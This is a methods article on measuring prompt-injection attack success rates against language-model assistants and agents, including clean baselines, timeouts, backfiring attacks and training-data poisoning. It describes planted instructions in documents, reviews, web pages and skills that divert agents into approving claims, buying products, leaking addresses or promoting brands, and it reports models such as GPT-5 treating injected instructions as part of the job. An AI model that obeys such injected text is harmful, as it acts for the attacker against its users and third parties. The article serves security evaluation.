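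Severity, the headline number, was about 0.99 in the first and third attempts and again when Biswas used only genuine attacks inside documents, so it could not have revealed the faults. A miss is by definition a score below the detector's threshold, and the highest threshold was 0.028, so severity could never fall below 0.97. (Biswas acknowledges this floor, and found that missed attacks usually scored well below the threshold.) The harmless documents exposed two of the faults. In the second attempt the detector flagged nearly all of them, and in the third they scored about the same as the attacks.

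These three faults concern the detectors' scores. To test whether the attacks worked, Biswas also ran them on two Qwen2.5 models summarising each document, then subtracted the clean rate. The ASR was 41% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 43% on the 3-billion-parameter one. The clean rates were near zero, as with the attacker's link in LongPIBench, so the accuracy of these figures depends mainly on the items and the scorer.

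### Too weak to finish the attack

In WASP, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". An attacker's goal on a website can take several steps, and an agent that abandons the user's task may still click on the wrong thing. The rate of completed attacks is

ASR = P(diverted) × P(completes the attack, if diverted)

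Suppose injected text diverts one agent from the user's task in 60% of attacked runs, and the agent completes the attack in 10% of those, for an ASR of 6%. Its replacement is diverted in 20% of attacked runs but completes the attack in 90% of those, for an ASR of 18%. The replacement resists the injected text better but completes the attack three times as often. Both agents have a clean rate of zero, so subtracting it doesn't help explain the difference.

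Reporting diversions and completed attacks separately reveals errors that subtraction does not remove. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) ran WASP with later models and counted any diversion as a success, even if the attacker's goal failed. Without the paper's proposed defence, success rates were 36.1% to 61.1% on the imitation Reddit site and 14.6% to 29.2% on the imitation GitLab. A reader who took these as rates of completed attacks would overestimate the damage.

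The tester can measure ability directly by giving the model the attacker's task as an ordinary request from the user. Shaw used a simpler test of ten trivial tasks that need a tool. qwen2.5-coder:7b failed all ten because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. Gemma 4 12B passed all ten, although an earlier evaluation had concluded that it could not use tools. The test environment in that evaluation was missing the files that the tasks needed.

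Trivial tasks set only a minimum. In a smaller test by Biswas, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model followed all 13 injected instructions to use emoji but only one of 13 to write its text backwards. It may have ignored the other 12, or it may be bad at reversing text. Asking it to reverse a summary without an attack would help show which explanation is right.

If incompetence were the main protection, more capable models should complete more attacks. WASP's scores are from 2025 and describe models that have since been replaced, and later results point in different directions:

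- In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which tested models that rank search results, larger models were usually easier to manipulate. The trend was fairly steady for Gemma 3 and erratic for Qwen 3, where one attack succeeded 75.3% of the time on the smallest model and 3.3% on the next size up.
- In *RIPA* (2026), which tested models that control robots, Llama 3.3 70B was vulnerable to every attack every time. A direct order to override its instructions never worked on the much smaller Llama 3 8B, though two other attacks always did.
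- *When the Spec Sheet Lies* found the larger models from well-known AI companies more resistant.
- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable and had the worst rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the best.

INFUSE also found a weak correlation (−0.28) between ASR and scores on a general knowledge test, but it covered only 16 models, too few to distinguish that value from zero. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%) and the newer GPT-5.4. When GPT-5 followed injected instructions, it often treated them as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs, including those where the attack failed.

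These results don't refute Evtimov and colleagues, because an overall ASR depends on both how often a model is diverted and whether it can finish the attack. INFUSE's two scorers roughly separate these factors. For Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the program found concrete results about half as often as the judge detected any influence, while for GPT-5 the two rates were almost equal. This pattern fits weaker models often being diverted without finishing the attack, but the evidence is only suggestive, since for GPT-5.4 the program found more successes than the judge did. Capability alone is therefore a poor guide to ASR, and a low ASR on a weak model may not last after an upgrade.

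### Runs that end without a result

An agent that crashes, runs out of time or reaches its spending limit has not carried out the attack, but it hasn't resisted it either. *RIPA* counted runs that timed out with an unknown outcome as failed attacks. In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR by the judge's verdicts, 3.2%, because a cost limit cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating that figure as a sign of robustness.

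This fault usually lowers the completion rate for the user's task as well. Without an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.5% of INFUSE's tasks, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0%. A tester who sees both a low ASR and a low completion rate should check how the runs ended. If runs often hit a limit even without an attack, the tester should raise the limit before comparing models.

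For the expense assistant, suppose 40 of the 200 attacked runs time out and 72 of the remaining 160 approve the claim. Counting the timeouts as failed attacks gives 36%. Dropping them gives 72/160, or 45%, which is right only if runs that would have approved the claim are as likely to time out as runs that would not have. The note might cause timeouts by leading the assistant to take many extra steps. Without that assumption, the tester can say only that the rate lies between 36% (no timed-out run would have approved) and 56% (all of them would have).

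A model's inaction can also be the harm, because an attacker may want only to stop the user's work. Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR was 8.4%, but its completion of the user's tasks fell by 22.4 points under attack. It refused explicitly in only 0.1% of runs, so refusals don't explain the loss.

### Attacks that backfire

The faults described so far that lower an ASR do so by hiding successful attacks. Injected text can also have a strong effect opposite to the one the attacker wanted. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents were about one brand, Edifier, and Paeng altered one of them to promote the brand. The table shows how often the Edifier product ranked in the model's top two.

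| Altered document | Claude Opus 4.6 (50 trials) | GPT-4o-mini (100 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 54% | 17% |
| Persuasive text only | 66% | 24% |
| Injected instruction only | 8% | 40% |
| Instruction, persuasive text and triple the length | 0% | 67% |

On Opus, the full attack removed every recommendation that Edifier would ordinarily have received. The net effect is −54 points, but the naive rate is 0%, which looks like perfect resistance. When Paeng replaced the document with a review of another brand, Opus still recommended the Edifier product 28% of the time. The attack was therefore worse for Edifier than losing the document, even though the other three documents were unchanged.

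Length doesn't explain the fall, since tripling the document's length with ordinary Edifier reviews gave 66%. Opus recommended other brands instead and never refused to answer. Paeng suggests that the model treats the whole brand as less trustworthy when it detects the instruction, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. Whatever the cause, someone could exploit the effect by planting a clumsy promotion in a competitor's document.

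The tester can detect this by subtracting the clean rate, keeping the sign of the result, and reporting each model separately. The instruction alone moved GPT-4o-mini by +23 points and Opus by −46, so their average of −11.5 would misrepresent both models.

The choice of cases also matters. All 200 expense claims are late, so a note that makes the assistant suspicious can only improve its score, even if it would also lead the assistant to reject valid claims. Suppose the tester adds 100 claims filed on time, and the assistant approves 95 of them without the note and 70 with it. The note has then cost up to 25 employees money they were owed. If the tester had used only late claims, the same suspicion would have looked like a defence.

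### Errors the attacker did not choose

An attack can also produce wrong answers that are neither the lure nor its opposite. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied false statements in a model's training data, where an attacker needs to add nothing to the prompt. They trained one copy of each model on documents that gave some countries the wrong capital and another on matching documents with the right one. Each copy then answered questions in a game that ends with a choice among eight cities. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

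| City chosen | True documents | False documents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True capital | 88.1% | 61.7% | −26.4 |
| Injected capital | 3.1% | 13.4% | +10.3 |
| Another city | 8.8% | 24.9% | +16.1 |

A tester who counted only the injected capital would report a net effect of 10.3 points and miss more than half of the damage. Subtracting the rise in other errors from the rise in lures, as in the earlier difference-in-differences, would give −5.8 points and suggest that the false documents caused errors without steering the model toward the injected capital.

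That conclusion could be wrong because of how the game is designed. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities, and never sees all eight cities together. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best fit may be a third city that is neither the correct answer nor the attacker's target.

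Tian and Rizoiu checked this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. After training on false documents, its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separated the true capital from the injected one. Other questions put both capitals in the same group, so believing the false fact doesn't change the right answer, and accuracy on these rose from 73.1% to 76.2%. General confusion should have lowered accuracy on both kinds of question.

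The matched training matters as much here as the placebo does for injected text. In another test, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on a broad knowledge exam after training on false capitals than it had before any extra training. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than the copy trained on true capitals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the extra training itself rather than from the false capitals.

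When the expense assistant answers *escalate* on a late claim, this could be a compromise between the rule, which points to *reject*, and the note, which points to *approve*. Claims filed on time can test this, because for them both point to *approve*. If the note increases escalations only on late claims, the conflict is a more likely cause than general confusion.

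## Auditing a published attack success rate

Someone who reads that an assistant has an attack success rate of 45% usually can't rerun the test. But the paper or sales document often contains enough to work out how much of the 45% the attack could have caused. The reader can ask five questions in this order:

1. What did the scorer count as a success?
2. How often does that happen without an attack?
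3. Which cases are in the denominator?
4. How many clean runs support the clean rate?
5. Did the rules give one answer to each case?

The answer to the first question sometimes also answers the second. If success means something the model would never do unprompted, the clean rate is close to zero, and the number of clean runs hardly matters. But when success means that the model gives one of three ordinary answers, the reader needs the answers to all five questions.

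### Working without a clean rate

Suppose the makers of the expense assistant publish only that it approved 90 of 200 late claims with the note. The table shows what that result would mean at four possible clean rates.

| Assumed clean rate | Net effect | Fewest of the 90 approvals that the note caused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 points | 90 |
| 10% | 35 points | 70 |
| 30% | 15 points | 30 |
| 45% | 0 points | 0 |

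Given the earlier limits on attribution, the note could have caused all 90 approvals in every row, so the published 45% is an upper bound on capture whatever the clean rate. It is also an upper bound on the net effect, which is negative if the clean rate is above 45%, because the attack then reduced approvals.

It is often easier to work out what clean rate would overturn the claim. If the success rate with the note is 45%, the claim that the note adds at least 20 points is true only if the clean rate is 25% or lower. A reader who knows the task can judge whether that is likely.

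The same reasoning applies to comparisons between attack success rates. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents with planted product reviews. One agent, BrowserUse, bought the attacker's product 70.8% of the time when it was the kind of product the user wanted, and 30.6% of the time when it was a different kind. The comparison doesn't include purchase rates from clean runs, without the planted reviews. An agent asked for one pair of headphones is more likely to buy another pair than a kettle, so some of the 40-point gap might exist without an attack. For such errors to explain the whole gap, the agent would have to choose that particular similar product in at least 40% of clean runs, which is implausible in a shop with many alternatives. Similarity therefore probably helps the attacker, though perhaps by less than 40 points.

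Other numbers in the same paper can narrow the range. If the lure is always a wrong answer, the clean lure rate can't be higher than the clean error rate. The expense assistant handles 60% of the claims correctly in clean runs, so a reader who knew only that could conclude that the clean lure rate is at most 40% and the net effect is at least 5 points.

The weakest attack in a results table also gives a rough ceiling on the clean rate for the same model and cases, unless that attack lowered the rate. In LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues tested eight models on four tasks, and the clean rate was no higher than the weakest attack's rate in any of the 32 combinations. On GPT-4o's code reviews, the ceiling and the clean rate were both 27%. On Llama-3.1-8B's paper reviews, the ceiling was useless because every attack succeeded 100% of the time, while the clean rate was 3%.

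The difference between two attacks' success rates doesn't depend on the clean rate if both attacks were run on the same model and cases, because the same clean rate is subtracted from each. GPT-4.1 approved 86% of code changes under the authority attack and 30% when the attacker just appended an instruction, a difference of 56 points with or without the subtraction. The ratio does change, from about 3 to about 20, because subtracting the clean rate of 27% leaves net effects of 59 and 3 points.

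Different models have different clean rates, which don't cancel. With the appended instruction, Qwen3-8B approved 75% of code changes and Llama-3.2-3B approved 57%, so Qwen looks much easier to attack. Their clean rates were 26% and 9%, and the net effects are 49 and 48 points. (Abbott's correction still puts Qwen about 13 points higher, because Qwen had fewer changes left to win over.)

### A rare action or one of a few answers

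Without an attack, the eight models in LongPIBench wrote the attacker's link in the email task 0% to 3% of the time, depending on the model, but approved the code change, a yes-or-no decision, 9% to 27% of the time. GPT-4o, for example, never wrote the link but often approved the change.

The number of options is only a rough guide to the clean rate, which depends on the cases as well as the answer format. Deciding whether a job applicant is qualified is also a yes-or-no question, but the models classified only 5% to 8% of the unaltered résumés as qualified. A benchmark with stronger applicants would presumably have a higher clean rate.

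Researchers can also design an attack so that the clean rate has to be near zero, for example by promoting a brand they invented. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test 13 models that search the web and recommend products or services. Each model answered 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, once with ordinary search results and once under each of six attack conditions, for a total of 44 clean and 264 attacked cases per model. In the attacked cases, planted pages promoted the invented brand. No model recommended it in any of the 572 clean runs, after the researchers corrected one mistaken label from the language-model judge. Attack success ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and subtracting the clean rate doesn't change these figures.

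The clean runs alone would be weak support for the lowest attack success rates. With no recommendations in 44 runs, a model's true clean rate could still be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence, while GPT-5.4-mini's attack success rate was 0.8%. A model is also very unlikely to recommend a brand that exists only on the planted pages, which is stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues checked the invented names and replaced those, across 14 tasks, that belonged to real products. Otherwise, a model might have recommended one of those products in a clean run. The zero clean rates for the risky tool in *From Storage to Steering* are less secure because that tool was always available to the agent.

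In one of the shopping attacks of Wang and colleagues, a planted review is meant to make the agent post the user's address in a public review, which it has no reason to do otherwise. In another, the planted review is meant to make the agent cancel a purchase, but the user has already asked it to read the reviews and then either buy or cancel. According to the judge's instructions for this second attack, the agent would be very unlikely to cancel without the planted review. That may be true, but it is an assumption about the clean rate, not a measurement. The researchers report attack success rates of 42% to 69% for planted text across all the attack goals combined, depending on the agent and model. A reader can accept a success rate for the address attack as it stands, but would need clean runs before accepting one for the cancellation attack.

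### A clean rate for a different outcome

Wang and colleagues ran 60 of their cases without an attack, three times each, making 180 runs for each of the four combinations of agent and model. Under attack, agents strayed from the user's task 16 to 27 percentage points more often and showed erratic behaviour, such as looping, 1 to 15 points more often. So the attacks do disrupt the agents. But this check does not show how often the agents do what the attacker wants when there is no attack.

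The published check also gives only the gaps between the rates with planted text and the clean rates, and the reader can't recover the clean rates from the main results. BrowserUse with GPT-5 strayed from the task in 19.2% of all runs with planted text, and its gap in the check was 20.6 points. Subtracting the gap from the 19.2% gives an impossible clean rate of −1.4%. The 60 cases in the check are evidently a different mix from the full set, so their gap can't correct the full set's rate.

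*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar baseline for agents that use "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. The attacker tampers with a skill or its accompanying files. On 60 cases, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50.0% of the users' tasks with clean skills and 31.7% with tampered ones. Because the agent failed half the tasks even with clean skills, a reader who saw only the second figure might wrongly blame the attacks for the entire 68.3% failure rate.

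That baseline covers only the user's task, not the attacker's goal, which the agent carried out in about 44% of runs. Jin and colleagues point out that 8 of the 19 attacked runs that completed the user's task also met the attacker's goal, so attack success is not just a by-product of failing the task. Some clean runs might still meet the attacker's goal, though in many cases they couldn't. For example, one attack gets the agent to copy a planted password into a finished web page, and a clean run has no such password to copy. For the other cases, the researchers could run their attack checks on the clean runs they already have, which would take almost no extra work.

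The clean and attacked rates also need to come from the same model. Liu and colleagues say they tested defences against the authority attack on Llama-3.1-8B, and the clean rates they give for the undefended model match its results elsewhere in the paper. But the attacked rates they give, 97% for the email link and 94% for code approval, match the results for Qwen3-8B. Elsewhere in the paper, the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B reaches only 70% and 87%. The match with Qwen3-8B could be a coincidence, but which attacked rates are used affects how much credit the defences deserve. With one defence, PromptLocate, the email rate was 45%, which is 52 points below 97% but only 25 below 70%.

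### Denominators and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues describe their test as 308 cases per model, but 44 of those are clean. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand 83 times, which is 31.4% of the 264 attacked cases and 26.9% of all 308. The paper correctly uses 31.4%. A reader comparing two papers should recalculate at least one rate from the counts to check that neither paper's denominator includes clean runs, failed runs or screened-out items.

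The overall success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Averaged over the 13 models, success was 0.3% when the attacker hid an instruction in a page's code and 37.2% when several planted pages cited one another. The overall average of 13.4% weights all six conditions equally, though a real attacker would probably skip the ones that rarely work.

The denominator of an attack success rate can include runs in which the agent never reaches the attack. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent started at the shop's home page and 97.2% when it started at the planted review. Wang and colleagues examined the agents' recorded steps and attribute the difference to runs that failed before reaching the review. The 70.8% figure is a reasonable estimate of the risk to this agent's users, while the 97.2% figure is a better estimate of how the agent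 reacts to the planted review.

A clean rate can also be based on fewer runs than it appears to be. The 60 cases in SkillSafetyBench's clean comparison come from 47 original tasks, 13 of which appear in two cases. Jin and colleagues ran each original task once and counted those 13 results twice. If the clean and attacked runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 18-point fall in task success would be about −1 to 38 points. Comparing each attacked run with the clean run of the same original task would probably narrow the interval.

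The same 60 attacked cases, run three times, gave 25, 25 and 29 attack successes. The total is fairly stable, but the attack may have succeeded on different cases in the two runs that gave 25. The clean comparison has 23 attack successes, which matches none of the three runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Jin and colleagues exclude runs that have no task score, which might explain the difference. Readers could check this if the paper listed the exclusions beside each result.

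### When the answer key is doubtful

Besides counting recommendations, Chen and colleagues used a language-model judge to score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's claim. Answers given without an attack should score close to 0. They averaged 0.106, but 38 of the 572 scored 0.5 or more, mostly on health questions where the reference answer was more cautious than current clinical guidelines. An answer that followed the guidelines could therefore score as if an attack had partly succeeded.

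Chen and colleagues subtract the clean score from the score under attack for the same model and question. The shift averages 0.69 when the attack succeeds and 0.01 when it fails. They also count "silent shifts", failed attacks that still moved the answer by at least 0.3. These make up 15.0% of the failures when the planted pages cite one another.

Part of that 15.0% is probably noise. Each model answered each question only once without an attack, and the researchers subtracted that same clean score from all six attacked scores, so one unusual clean answer affects six results. The two attacks that hid text in a page's code almost never succeeded. When they failed, they lowered the average score slightly, but 2.5% and 2.7% of those failures still count as silent shifts. If those shifts are mostly chance, the citing pages silently moved the answer in about 12% of the attacks that failed. A second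 clean run of each question would give a better estimate.

Subtraction can work even when a task has no correct answers, because a model's results under attack can be compared with its own results on the same inputs without the attack. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, a report from the Wharton business school, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) took 72 student essays and 72 research papers and hid instructions in them to award full marks. Each model marked every paper out of ten, ten times without an instruction and ten times with each of six versions of the instruction, which varied in length and position. Across three frontier models, the instructions raised marks by an average of about 2.6 percentage points, or a quarter of a mark out of ten.

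### Where subtraction changes the conclusion

The table compares results from these studies. For the last row, only the difference is available.

| Study and outcome | Clean | Attacked | Difference in points | Does the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B rates a paper 8 or 9 out of 9 | 3% | 100% | 97 | No |
| Liu and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B passes a job applicant | 7% | 100% | 93 | No |
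| Liu and colleagues: GPT-4.1 approves a code change (several simple tricks combined) | 27% | 41% | 14 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash recommends an invented brand | 0% | 31.4% | 31.4 | No |
| Wang and colleagues: agent picks a product with a doctored picture | 10% | 76.7% | 66.7 | No |
| Jin and colleagues: agent fails the user's task | 50.0% | 68.3% | 18.3 | Yes |
| Wanjura and colleagues: average mark, three frontier models | – | – | 2.6 | Already subtracted |

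Two-thirds of GPT-4.1's 41% attack success rate is present without an attack, so the 41% overstates the model's weakness to the attack. With 100 cases in each condition, the confidence interval for the remaining 14 points runs from about 1 to 27, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. For Llama-3.1-8B, no plausible error in a clean rate of 3% or 7% would make the model look resistant to the attack.

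Wang and colleagues' test of a doctored product picture has one control but lacks another that could change a conclusion. They asked an agent to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi, 30 times per condition. Adding false bestseller badges to the picture of the 15-pack raised the number of times the agent chose it from 3 to 23. When the 15-pack also had a low rating, the agent chose it 7 times, and they conclude that a low rating weakens the effect of the badges without removing it. But they don't report a test of the low rating with the original picture. If the agent would still choose the low-rated pack 3 times in 30 without the badges, the rise to 7 could easily be chance (p = 0.30). If it would never choose that pack without them, the badges add 23 percentage points and the conclusion holds.

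Even after correction, an average can hide effects that matter. Wharton's average of 2.6 points is negligible for most grading, as Wanjura and colleagues say. But a long instruction at the beginning or middle of a research paper added more than 10 points for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the three models in that average. The instructions added nearly 20 points for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that the average excludes. Someone choosing a model to mark papers needs the figure for that model.

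Clean runs also help interpret an attack success rate of zero. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues asked two models ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI assistant. When planted pages promoted a fake add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it all ten times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In the clean runs, however, Claude gave no useful answer to any of the questions, and for eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. Claude's attack success rate is zero with or without subtracting the clean-run rate, but this result doesn't show that it can tell a fake add-on from a real one.

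### A reporting template

Most of the uncertainty in this audit would disappear if papers reported a few more counts. The template below uses invented figures for the expense assistant. The exclusions row should include runs that a third party stopped. In one SkillSafetyBench run, for example, the model provider's filter halted the task, and the benchmark recorded the attack as not observed.

| Item | Entry for the expense assistant |
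|---|---|
| Success criterion | The final decision on a late claim is *approve* |
| Both rates | With the note, 90 of 200 (45%); without it, 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Transition table, clean answer to attacked answer | Lure: 48 lure, 9 correct, 3 other error |
| | Correct: 32 lure, 73 correct, 15 other error |
| | Other error: 10 lure, 2 correct, 8 other error |
| Repeated-run variation | Two clean runs disagreed about approval on 24 of 200 claims |
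| Exclusions | No claims dropped, no timeouts, note present in all 200 attacked inputs |
| Doubtful rules | "Within 30 days" has no starting date, so *approve* is defensible on all 200 claims |
| Interval | Net effect of 15 points, 95% interval 8 to 22, treating claims as independent |
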